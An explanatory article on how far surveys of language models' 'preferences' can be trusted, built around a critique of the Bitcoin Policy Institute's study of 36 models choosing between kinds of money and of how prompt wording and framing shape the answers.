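# How reliable are surveys of language models' preferences when interest groups run them?

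## What it means to survey a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Surveying one means asking it a set of questions, usually many times and often alongside other models, and counting the answers. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes how academics have done this for some years with questionnaires from political science, including the US General Social Survey. Some of that work uses models as cheap stand-ins for human respondents. Advocacy groups, marketers and politicians have also taken up the method, asking models which asset, product or policy is best and publishing the result as what "AI prefers".

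The claim that AI models prefer Bitcoin comes from such a survey. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Study* (2026), 36 models answered questions about money and chose Bitcoin, a digital currency that no government issues, in 48.3% of responses, more often than any other option. This figure measures an elicited preference, meaning the option that models favour when someone asks them in a particular way. Whether it shows anything beyond that depends on what "prefer" means for a program.

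### Four readings of "prefers"

In its strongest form, the claim is that the model has a lasting tendency to favour Bitcoin, regardless of the wording, the setting or the role that the prompt assigns. Researchers disagree about how far models have such tendencies. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) divides earlier work into studies that treat a model as a coherent entity with stable properties and studies that check whether those properties persist when the test changes.

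On a more modest reading, a survey measures what a model tends to advise. If someone with a little money saved asks a chatbot where to keep it, the answer the chatbot gives most often is the model's default recommendation. This matters because people ask such questions and may act on the answers. The recommendation can differ from what the same model picks in a thought experiment, since sensible advice to a renter has to consider whether they can pay next month's rent.

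The claim could instead be about what models do. Companies now run models as agents, which take actions as well as write text, and an agent with a budget would have to hold the money in some form. Economists separate stated preference, what a respondent reports it would choose, from revealed preference, what it chooses when the choice has effects. The Institute asked how models would transact "if they were operating as autonomous economic agents", and then described the answers as "revealed preferences". By the economists' definition, the answers are stated preferences, because the scenarios were hypothetical. Some computer scientists use the terms more loosely. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) counts a model's pick in an imagined scenario as revealed and its answer to a general question as stated.

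The percentage may mostly reflect how often a view appears in the model's training text. Bitcoin's supporters write a great deal about money, and the phrase "store of value" probably appears near "Bitcoin" more often than near "savings account". An answer that only reproduces this association is evidence of what people write online rather than of the model's preferences. The Institute itself lists training data among the influences on its results.

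A survey can support one of these readings without supporting the others, and news coverage does not always distinguish them. Digital Watch's *AI models favour Bitcoin over fiat in landmark study* opened with the claim that AI agents "consistently reach for Bitcoin", without mentioning the role the models had been assigned.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes its whole input as one stretch of text. The input contains the user's question, or prompt, usually preceded by a system prompt. The system prompt gives standing instructions from a company or a surveyor, and often assigns the model a role. From this text the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw, called sampling,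 is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, which raises the odds between any two candidates to the power 1/T. If a model answers "Bitcoin" 60% of the time and "dollars" 40% at temperature 1, odds of 1.5 to 1, the same unchanged model answers "Bitcoin" 69% of the time at 0.5 and about 88% at 0.2. At 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the answer is nearly fixed. A percentage over repeated runs therefore differs from a percentage of voters, because 88% may reflect a mild lean and a low temperature.

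In practice, temperature seems to change survey results less than it mathematically could. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, sampled answers from nine open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices settled quickly, and the pattern held when temperature, wording and order changed. But the models agreed very little with one another, even about their top choices. There may therefore be an answer to what a particular model prefers but none to what AI in general prefers, and an average over 36 models depends on which 36 are included.

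Before anyone surveys a language model, its developer has put it through post-training, which adjusts its behaviour after it has learned from raw text. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in *Position*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Post-training often teaches a model to hedge on questions of value, but a model that hedges can still have a leaning. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, relies on earlier evidence that a forced choice, which rules out "neither" and "equal", still reveals one. A surveyor can therefore extract an opinion that ordinary users of the same model would seldom see.

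### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the extent that its result stays the same when features that should not matter change. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to survey items under a baseline wording with their answers under other wordings. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over three rewordings, GPT-4o averaged 0.96 and Falcon 3 averaged 0.52. Two pollsters with slightly different questionnaires would therefore get nearly the same results from GPT-4o, but could easily get different ones from Falcon 3.

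Validity is how far a measurement captures what its users claim it captures. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who rates chatbot answers for how "helpful" they are but always takes the word to mean "informative". The ratings will come out the same next month, so they are reliable, but they measure informativeness. Similarly, a model asked a hundred times which asset will best keep its value over thirty years may answer "Bitcoin" every time. Those answers would be a very reliable measure of the model's forecast, but not necessarily of its preferences, since plenty of people could make the same forecast and still want their wages in a bank account.

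### How a person answers, and what differs for a model

The standard account of how people answer survey questions comes from Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, whose book *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000) divides the work into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller operations inside each. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) found the scheme still productive, though it neglects people's motives and the social side of an interview. The scheme describes human minds, and a model may not go through the same stages, but it still works well as a checklist because something different happens at every step.

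People interpret a question by working out what the questioner wants to know, and they rely on conversational conventions to do it. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reports that respondents give more weight to information that comes late in a question because they presume that background comes first and the important part last. A model has only its input text. It can't see an interviewer's face or tell who is asking unless the text indicates it, which means a line that casts it as a trader can influence its answer in a way that it might not influence a person's. Gu and colleagues propose that a model infers from the scenario which principle should govern its answer, and that a small change to the scenario can therefore lead it to apply a different principle. They observed only the outputs, so this mechanism remains a hypothesis.

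For a person, retrieval means searching memory for events such as a bank failing or a cousin buying Bitcoin in 2013. A model has no such memories. It has parameters shaped by other people's accounts of such events, plus whatever text the current session contains, which can contaminate the answer. Gu and colleagues warn that when a general question and a specific one share a chat, the model often keeps its second answer consistent with its first, and they call for a new chat for every prompt. Models make better subjects than people in this respect, since a surveyor can clear the session and ask again.

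A person then combines what has come to mind into one judgement, but it is doubtful that a model does. A model sometimes chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single ranking can produce. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. If so, a model's "favourite money" could be the top choice in whichever ranking the prompt brings up.

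The last step is the response itself, when people fit their judgement to the options offered and edit it, often to look better. The closest equivalent to this editing in a model is the effect of post-training, which varies between models. In *MillStone* (2025), a test on controversial issues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position in more than 30% of its responses on 19 issues (17.8% of those tested), while the other models rarely refused. Refusals also depend on the prompt. In one experiment in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), about an energy law, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt gave them no motive for their opinion. The older Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only under prompts that appealed to party identification. A surveyor who drops the refusals and reports percentages of the remaining answers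 is therefore polling a different mix of models under each prompt.

### Answers without opinions

The four-step account assumes that the respondent has something to retrieve. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse gave reasons to doubt this, which Smith (1981) retells in *Nonattitudes*. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and answers two years apart correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.5. Yet the overall totals hardly changed, and answers four years apart typically matched as well as answers two years apart. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes should have accumulated over time. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and picked an answer to oblige the interviewer or to hide their ignorance. He called such answers non-attitudes.

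His model had two groups, people whose views never change and people who answer at random. If 30% hold fixed views and the other 70% toss a coin, 65% of the sample will give the same answer twice, and a reader of the table will think most people have settled views. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the model fitted the data almost perfectly. Critics such as Christopher Achen blamed the changing answers on the questions instead of the respondents. Smith took a position between the two, describing a continuum from no attitude through loose and changeable ones to settled conviction.

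George Bishop and others at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had made up. By Smith's account, 33% took a side. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions" (University of Cincinnati, *Vanity Fair*, 2019). *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that the share fell to around one in ten when interviewers began by offering people the option of having no opinion. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) attributes much of the effect to pressure from the form of the question and the way interviewers handled "don't know" answers.

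These people's answers were mostly systematic, reflecting the question's wording and their general outlook. Smith explains that many respondents who were asked about the Monetary Control Act, an obscure law on bank regulation, seem to have reasoned that they favoured controlling inflation, that the Act sounded like a way to do it, and that they therefore favoured the Act.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models choose between pairs of names, numbers and cities under 50 prompts. Regular preferences appeared, though it is hard to see why a program would like one number more than another, and the choice of prompt activated or suppressed them. This is in some tension with the stability that Huang and Diggans found for flights and restaurants. The results may differ partly because travel and meals, unlike bare numbers, come with familiar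 reasons for choosing.

Converse's test, whether answers change over time, is of little use for language models. At temperature 0 a model will give the same answer to the same question whether or not that answer reflects a preference, so surveyors have to reword the question rather than repeat it two years later, as he did. Adding an invented currency to the list of options would be the closest match to Bishop's experiment.

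The training text is full of arguments about Bitcoin, so a pure non-attitude seems unlikely. The answer better fits what Ghafouri and colleagues call a constructed preference, which the respondent assembles on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent. Such an answer carries some information about which considerations matter, but it is a poor guide to answers in other contexts. Ghafouri and colleagues were writing about the people who rate chatbot answers. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so some of the human judgements used in post-training may be non-attitudes themselves.

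### Who runs these surveys

A sponsor is an organisation that designs, pays for or publishes a survey and has a stake in its result. AI companies have an interest in showing that their models are even-handed, or at least more even-handed than a rival's. Marketing firms can sell a client the news that chatbots recommend its product, or sell it help in changing the answer if they don't. Politicians can present an answer they like as impartial support for a policy and one they dislike as proof of bias. Advocacy institutes get a headline and apparently neutral support for a cause they already hold. A stake does not make a finding false, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which describes itself as nonpartisan, reported results that complicated its story, such as a range from 91.3% for one model to 18.3% for another. It also concluded that demand for Bitcoin payment infrastructure built for AI agents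 is growing and that policymakers and financial institutions need to prepare.

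## The Bitcoin Policy Institute survey, step by step

According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology*, the researchers set out to learn what money AI models choose when framed as autonomous economic agents with "complete, unbiased freedom" to pick. The institute's press release of 3 March 2026 mentions this framing in its first sentence but not in its headline claim that AI models "overwhelmingly prefer" Bitcoin and other digital money to traditional currency.

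The researchers wrote 28 scenarios, seven for each of four functions of money. Money is a store of value when people save it, a medium of exchange when they pay with it and a unit of account when they set prices in it. The fourth function, settlement, is the final discharge of a debt, for example between companies in two countries. Each of the 36 models answered every scenario nine times, with three seeds at each of three temperatures (0, 0.3 and 0.7). A seed is a number that fixes the software's random draws so that other people can repeat them. This produced 252 answers per model and 9,072 in all.

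No scenario came with a list of options. The models wrote free text, and a judge model, meaning a second language model that sorts answers into categories, decided which kind of money each answer favoured. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also one of the 36 models in the survey. It had seven categories:

- Bitcoin, including the Lightning Network, a system for fast and cheap Bitcoin payments
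- other cryptocurrencies, such as Ethereum
- stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed price, usually one US dollar
- fiat and bank money, meaning government-issued currency, bank deposits and ordinary payment companies
- tokenised real-world assets, such as gold or shares in the form of digital tokens
- units of energy or computing power
- unclassified

The Institute also published the judge's instructions. If a model split its money between several assets, the judge had to classify the answer by the largest share. If a model chose gold, the judge had to count it as tokenised gold, on the grounds that an AI cannot hold metal. These rules can change the percentages. The repeats at temperature 0 probably add little information.

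### The system prompt, clause by clause

Before each scenario, the model read a system prompt of four short paragraphs. The prompt begins by telling the model that it is an autonomous AI agent in "a digital economy", managing its own computing resources and dealing with other agents and with people. This role makes some kinds of money more practical than others. An agent that lives entirely online has no use for banknotes, and it may struggle to open a bank account because banks ask for legal identity. The prompt mentions neither problem, but at least one model raised the second. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models*, a page of results for all 36, includes an answer in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives its lack of "legal personhood" as a reason to avoid banks and hold Bitcoin itself.

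Next, the prompt states that the agent has no inherent loyalty to any currency, payment system or financial institution. This is even-handed, since it also rules out loyalty to Bitcoin, but it removes little that would favour Bitcoin. Most people keep their money in dollars or euros because they receive wages and owe rent and taxes in that currency, not out of loyalty. The imaginary agent has no such ties, so the scenario as a whole removes the main practical reason for holding national currency.

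The prompt then tells the agent to decide "purely" on the properties of each kind of money, and it lists eight: reliability, speed, cost-efficiency, censorship resistance, programmability, counterparty risk, volatility and the long-term preservation of value. Censorship resistance means no bank, company or government can block a payment. Programmability means software can attach conditions to money, such as releasing a payment only on delivery. Counterparty risk is the risk that whoever owes the money, such as a bank, fails to pay. Bitcoin does well on censorship resistance and counterparty risk, and its supporters often recommend it in those terms.

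The list doesn't consist only of Bitcoin's strengths, since it includes volatility, which counts heavily against Bitcoin. (The Bitcoin Policy Institute leaves volatility out of the prompt summary on its methodology page, although the prompt includes it.) The larger problem is that the list doesn't name wide acceptance, deposit insurance or the chance of getting money back after a fraud, all of which favour bank money. A model that follows the word "purely" has no reason to consider them, except perhaps under "reliability".

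In the prompt's third paragraph, the institute asks the model for a clear preference and says it need not be neutral. This is reasonable, because a survey full of hedged answers would not be very informative, but it makes a slight lean and a firm conviction look the same in the results. The institute adds to the pressure in several scenarios by asking for a "single" instrument, which rules out spreading the money across several assets, as a cautious financial adviser would probably suggest.

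The last paragraph forbids disclaimers about being an AI and asks the model to engage as "a genuine economic actor making real decisions". The decisions were not real, so a model that pointed this out would have been correct. The Bitcoin Policy Institute reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 frequently broke character or refused to engage, and 36.9% of its answers were unclassified, the highest share of any model. Most of the others went along with the role. Each model already had an identity, a setting and a set of criteria when it reached the question, although the Institute calls its study a "blank-slate experiment".

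### The savings scenarios

The seven scenarios about storing value produced the survey's most lopsided result, so their wording matters most. They all give the model the role of an AI agent or the manager of a fund for agents, which repeats the system prompt. In three, the task also includes independence from institutions or from any one country.

| Scenario | What the agent has to do | Asks for independence? |
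|---|---|---|
| Long-term reserve | Preserve the purchasing power of 100,000 units for 5 years | No |
| Inflation protection | Protect 50,000 units from long-term loss of purchasing power | No |
| Sovereign savings | Store 20,000 units with as little dependence as possible on any one third party, institution or platform | Yes, from institutions |
| Operational treasury | Choose the core holding of a 500,000-unit fund that needs both ready cash and lasting value | No |
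| Generational transfer | Pass 200,000 units to a successor agent in 10 to 20 years without relying on any one institution to survive | Yes, from institutions |
| Emergency reserve | Keep 30,000 units that the agent may need at short notice within 3 years | No |
| Value across jurisdictions | Store 75,000 units without a tie to any one country's monetary policy or banks | Yes, from any one country |

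A dollar account fails the last of these tests by definition, and Bitcoin passes all three. Gold would also pass if its owner could hold it directly, but the Institute codes gold as a token, which usually depends on the company that issues it. The inflation scenario is a borderline case. It presents inflation as the agent's main worry, and protection from inflation is one of the most common arguments for Bitcoin, but the scenario does not require independence.

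Even so, these scenarios can't account for the whole result. Each scenario received 324 answers (nine from each of 36 models), so the three that ask for independence received 972. Across all seven scenarios, models chose Bitcoin 1,794 times. If every answer to those three had been Bitcoin, models would still have chosen it in 822 of the 1,296 answers to the other four, or 63%. Making the same assumption about the inflation scenario leaves Bitcoin with at least 51% of the answers to the remaining three. Some of that may come from the system prompt, which preceded every scenario, but the wording of the savings questions alone did not produce the majority.

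The Bitcoin Policy Institute describes the subjects of the other 21 scenarios. The payment scenarios involve paying for computing power and services and making transfers between agents. Those on units of account concern pricing and the currency of contracts, and those on settlement include cross-border payments, disputes and irreversible transactions. Models chose Bitcoin least for settlement, although irreversibility might seem to favour it, since nobody can reverse a confirmed Bitcoin payment in the way a bank can reverse a card payment.

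### What the models chose

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* breaks the answers down by function, with 2,268 answers for each.

| Function | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Fiat and bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store of value | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Unit of account | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Medium of exchange | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
| Settlement | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% |
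| All answers | 48.3% | 33.2% | 8.9% |

The overall figure averages four very different results. The Institute gave each function equal weight by writing seven scenarios for each, though nothing about how agents use money requires this. Without the savings scenarios, stablecoins would have led by 42.0% to 38.0%. The breakdown by function is therefore more informative than the overall figure, and the Institute describes the split between Bitcoin for saving and stablecoins for spending as its most striking finding.

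The average also depends on which models were included. Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin 68% of the time, DeepSeek's 52%, Google's 43%, xAI's 39%, MiniMax's 35% and OpenAI's 26%. Twelve of the 36 models were Anthropic's, and no other developer had more than five. Among the 24 models from other companies, stablecoins led Bitcoin by 41.3% to 38.4%. Individual models differ even more, and the range in the press release is slightly too narrow, because the page of results by model lists GPT-5 Mini lower, at 17.1%.

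In the Institute's own table, the purpose of the money made more difference than the developer of the model. Bitcoin's share was 48 points higher for storing value than for settlement, while the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was 42 points. This contradicts the Institute's statement that the gap between the two developers was wider than any gap that model size, temperature or scenario type produced.

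Fiat did badly throughout and was no model's most common choice. The claim that 91% chose digital money over fiat leaves out the 304 answers that the judge could not classify; as a share of all answers, the figure is 87.7%. The claim also treats stablecoins as a rival to fiat, although most of them track the dollar. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds* points out that the results look considerably different to anyone who sees stablecoins as an extension of the existing financial system.

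In 86 answers, models proposed pricing things in units of energy or computing power, such as kilowatt-hours or hours of graphics chip use. All 86 came from scenarios about units of account, and the Institute says that no prompt suggested the idea. This is some evidence that the open format worked as intended, because models could give answers that a multiple-choice survey might never have offered. However, the role assigned to the models may have encouraged these answers. The first paragraph of the system prompt says that the agent manages its own computational resources, which makes computing power an obvious unit for it to choose.

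Temperature hardly affected the results. Bitcoin's share went from 48.1% to 48.7% across the three settings, although six of the 36 models do not accept a temperature setting, so their runs differ only in label. The Institute concludes that the preferences "are embedded in model weights" and do not come from random sampling. Ruling out random sampling is reasonable and agrees with what Huang and Diggans found for flights and restaurants. But the results do not establish that the preferences are in the weights, the model's parameters, because every run used the same system prompt and scenarios, and a model that responds strongly to a prompt will also give steady answers at every temperature.

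### Do smarter models prefer Bitcoin more?

The Bitcoin Policy Institute says that more capable models choose Bitcoin more often, and suggests that better analysis leads models to "converge on Bitcoin" as they reason about money from first principles. If true, this would give people a reason to treat the models' choice as a discovery about money. As evidence, the Institute lists the rates at which four Anthropic models chose Bitcoin: 41.3% for Claude 3 Haiku, 82.1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 89.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.5.

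Those are four of Anthropic's 12 models, and the other eight fit the pattern much less well. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, chose Bitcoin 76.6% of the time. The drop from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 was much larger, from 88.5% to 52.0%, and Sonnet 4.6 chose fiat in 27.0% of its answers, while Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Bitcoin only 23.8% of the time, partly because many of its answers were unclassified.

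The results for other companies' newer models also give the claim little support. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose Bitcoin in 50.0% of answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 37.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose it in 37.3% and GPT-5.2 in 18.3%. DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2 both chose it in close to 59%.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute ranks the models by their scores on the Intelligence Index, which is produced by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 36, at 57, and it preferred stablecoins. In its notes, the Institute describes this result as "directly contradicting the idea that smarter models prefer Bitcoin", and it makes a similar comment about GPT-5.2. The Institute still presents that idea as a finding on the main page, and it also says in the press release that preference for Bitcoin rose with capability.

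The results also count against the idea that careful reasoning leads to Bitcoin. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, generally chose Bitcoin less often than other models from the same company. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 chose it 32.1% of the time, against 56% to 60% for DeepSeek's three chat models. MiniMax's four reasoning models ranged from 26.2% to 35.3%, while its M2-her, which is built for dialogue and roleplay, reached 53.2%. This one comparison proves little, since the models differ in other ways too, but it is consistent with the idea that playing the part of an independent agent pushes answers towards Bitcoin.

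The figures show that many Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 strongly preferred Bitcoin, and that this preference weakened in the next generation. They don't show a general link between a model's intelligence and its preference for Bitcoin.

### The Institute's case and Gilliam's objection

Three of the Institute's choices count in its favour, despite its weaker claims. Its researchers named no currency in the scenarios and offered no list, so they could not have steered models by the order or choice of options. They published the system prompt and the judge's instructions in full, which lets outsiders criticise the survey in this much detail. They also told the models to consider volatility, Bitcoin's most obvious weakness.

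The payment results also support the Institute's case, because they show that the models distinguished between uses of money, whatever effect the system prompt had. Every scenario used the same prompt, which mentioned censorship resistance and counterparty risk, yet models mostly chose stablecoins when the task was to pay for something. If the prompt had simply forced them to choose Bitcoin, they would have chosen it for payments too.

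The best-known objection concerns the prompt's wording. In *Will AIs choose bitcoin?*, an issue of a Blockworks newsletter on crypto and finance, Byron Gilliam suggests that the researchers "may have led the witness a little" with "crypto-coded terms" such as censorship resistance, programmability and long-term value preservation. For a decade, people have filled the internet with explanations of how crypto provides these things. On this view, the terms were enough to elicit the recommendation that usually follows them in the training text, without the prompt having to mention Bitcoin.

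Some of the published answers fit this account. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says that Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the highest Bitcoin share, consistently stressed self-custody (holding the access keys oneself instead of trusting a company with them), the elimination of counterparty risk, and censorship resistance. Two of those three reasons come almost word for word from the system prompt. But Bitcoin's fixed supply of 21 million coins also came up repeatedly in models' answers, and that argument came from training, since neither the system prompt nor the savings scenarios mention it.

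Gilliam's three terms also differ in how strongly they favour Bitcoin. Long-term value preservation is an ordinary aim of saving, and someone could use the phrase to sell gold or government bonds. Programmability favours crypto in general, and arguably Ethereum and the stablecoins that run on it more than Bitcoin. Censorship resistance most clearly separates Bitcoin from the rest, since the companies behind the main stablecoins can freeze them. The vocabulary therefore explains the rejection of fiat better than the choice of Bitcoin over stablecoins. Nobody can tell from the published answers alone how much it explains, because they all came from the same system prompt.

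Gilliam and the Bitcoin Policy Institute both attribute the models' answers to training data. Gilliam takes the survey as proof that the crypto community has "successfully flooded the training data with its worldview". In its limitations section, the Institute says that the results "indicate training data patterns, not prescriptive recommendations". It also concedes there that the system prompt's framing may influence the results, and that models' preferences do not predict what people and companies will adopt.

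These concessions are hard to reconcile with the Institute's forecast of growing demand, which appears on its main page under the heading "AI Agents Will Demand Bitcoin Infrastructure". The Institute also suggests there that the split between Bitcoin for savings and stablecoins for payments may be an "emergent optimal monetary structure", because models arrived at it "without being prompted". If the answers reflect patterns in the training text, the models' agreement is much weaker evidence for that idea. Writers have described Bitcoin as digital gold and stablecoins as digital cash for years, and the 36 models learned from overlapping collections of text, so their answers are not independent.

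Models may also describe their preferences differently when asked outside the role. When Gizmodo asked several chatbots about the study, Grok agreed with it, but ChatGPT and Claude objected to the idea that AI agents have a financial preference at all. Claude replied that the study measured the reasoning that appears "when models are framed as economic agents", not preferences. A chatbot's opinion of the study is weak evidence, but Claude's objection is slightly awkward for the Institute because Claude models produced its highest Bitcoin figures.

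### The follow-up on newer models

In the survey's limitations section, the Institute promised to test other framings and measure how much they changed the results. It has since published a follow-up, *Store of Value*, on 13 newer models from nine developers. Each model again gave 252 answers, for a total of 3,276. But the researchers kept the original questions, system prompt and classification method, so the follow-up tests whether newer models answer the same prompts in the same way, rather than how framing affects the answers.

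Bitcoin still led for savings, with 70.8% of answers, down from 79.1%. Stablecoins rose from 53.2% to 73.5% for payments and led for settlement with 46.9%. The biggest change was in the unit of account, where fiat and bank money rose from 15.7% to 46.9% and replaced Bitcoin as the top answer. The two surveys used different groups of models, from a different mix of developers, so the changes do not necessarily mean that any one company's models changed their answers.

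The Institute presents the follow-up as confirmation of its earlier results. That is fair for savings, but not for units of account, where fiat did well. Fiat's success there shows that the system prompt does not stop models from choosing ordinary money, and that the rejection of fiat, which the Institute had called one of the study's "most universal findings", was less universal than it looked.

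The follow-up is more careful about what it measured. The original used the term "revealed preferences", but the Bitcoin Policy Institute now describes the results as answers to economic questions and says that the study "does not observe agents spending or saving actual money". The evidence on framing comes from outside the Institute. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) varied how the question presents the choice and found that this strongly affects Bitcoin's rank among kinds of money.

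## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Pollsters measure the effect of wording with a split ballot. They divide a sample at random, give each half a different version of a question and compare the totals. Because the split is random, a large gap between the halves must come from the wording.

Donald Rugg published one of the first experiments on question wording in 1941. Half of the American respondents were asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing a speech and forbidding it amount to the same policy, yet 62% would not allow the speeches and only 46% would forbid them. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in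 the 1970s for their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become more tolerant by then, but the gap remained. In 1974 about 44% of respondents would not allow the speeches and about 28% would forbid them.

### Loaded terms, named criteria and reference points

A loaded term can change people's answers through the associations it carries. The best-documented example comes from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. Since 1984 it has asked some respondents about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". In 1985, 19.3% of the first group said the country spent too little, compared with 64.7% of the second. Smith (2006) combined 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents, in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time,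 1984-2004*. The gap averaged 43.7 points and never fell below 38. AP-NORC (2020) reported a gap of about the same size, 62% against 19%.

Early in the experiment, Smith used people's other answers to look for the reason the wording mattered (*That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*). People who found their taxes too high tended to oppose more spending on welfare but not on the poor. Attitudes to race predicted both answers about equally well, so they could not explain the difference. Smith concluded that "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy as well as poverty, and warned that a politician who saw only the welfare question might decide to cut public assistance "with impunity".

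The word "welfare" does not always lower support. In *Majorities of Republicans say immigrants and refugees receive too much government welfare*, YouGov asked half the respondents about government "welfare" and the other half the same questions about government "assistance", and the answers did not differ significantly. Perhaps the phrase "the poor" raises support as much as "welfare" lowers it.

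A question can also name the criterion by which people should judge. Support for spending was 26.3 points higher when the General Social Survey asked about "solving the problems of the big cities" than when it asked about "assistance to big cities". The longer phrase gives people a goal to weigh against the cost. But "improving and protecting the nation's health" raised support by only 1 point compared with "health", probably because everyone already assumes that health spending is meant to improve health. Naming a criterion therefore seems to matter most when people would not have thought of it themselves. This is relevant to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's system prompt, which listed eight properties of money, including some, such as censorship resistance, that few savers would mention unprompted.

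The third mechanism is the choice of reference point, which can change answers without a loaded word or a new criterion. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Other students read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them chose the certain option, though the outcomes were identical. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count improvements, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count losses. People also tend to avoid risk when choosing between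 gains and to take risks when they hope to avoid a loss.

### Existing policies and new ones

The current arrangement is also a reference point, because giving it up feels like a loss. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in language models, notes that Kahneman and colleagues linked this dislike of losses to status quo bias, the preference for current arrangements.

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada looked for status quo bias in chatbots in their paper *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications*. According to the university's press release, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), models said yes to a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% when it was new. The whole project used 11 models and nearly 55,000 prompts, but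 only part of it was a controlled test of wording.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test of six models on 24 policy dilemmas. The researchers wrote the dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and wrote each case in two versions, with the policy either new or already in force. Each model therefore answered 4,800 prompts, for 28,800 answers in total. A judge model sorted the answers into proceed, backtrack or unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

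In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The costs ran evenly from 1% to 100%, so if each model backed a policy whenever its cost was below some cut-off, the averages imply a cut-off of about 34% for starting a policy and about 70% for keeping one. These are rough estimates, since the real answers were less orderly, as the turbine case shows. But the difference is much larger than a slight caution about change would produce.

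ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. An odds ratio of 7.5 does not mean "7.5 times as often". The two percentages alone give a ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the dilemmas. The choice of language model accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

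The results for household decisions were weaker. Models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to an imaginary user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this finding tentative. They found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes, where 40% of suggestions were vegetarian or vegan, or in home heating, where 21% were heat pumps. According to the press release, models also recommend electric cars less often than people in the user's country already buy them, but this compares advice with sales, so it provides little evidence about the effect of wording.

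People show a similar bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling over driving. Half read that the layout was planned and half that it already existed. Those who read that it was planned rated it lower, and this difference in wording affected ratings more than being a cyclist or a regular driver did.

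The wording may also have raised the Bitcoin figure by removing status quo bias. The Institute's imaginary agent had no ties to any currency, so ordinary money had no advantage from already being in use. A survey that asked whether an agent paid in dollars should convert its savings to Bitcoin might well have produced a lower figure.

### Gains, losses and yes–no questions

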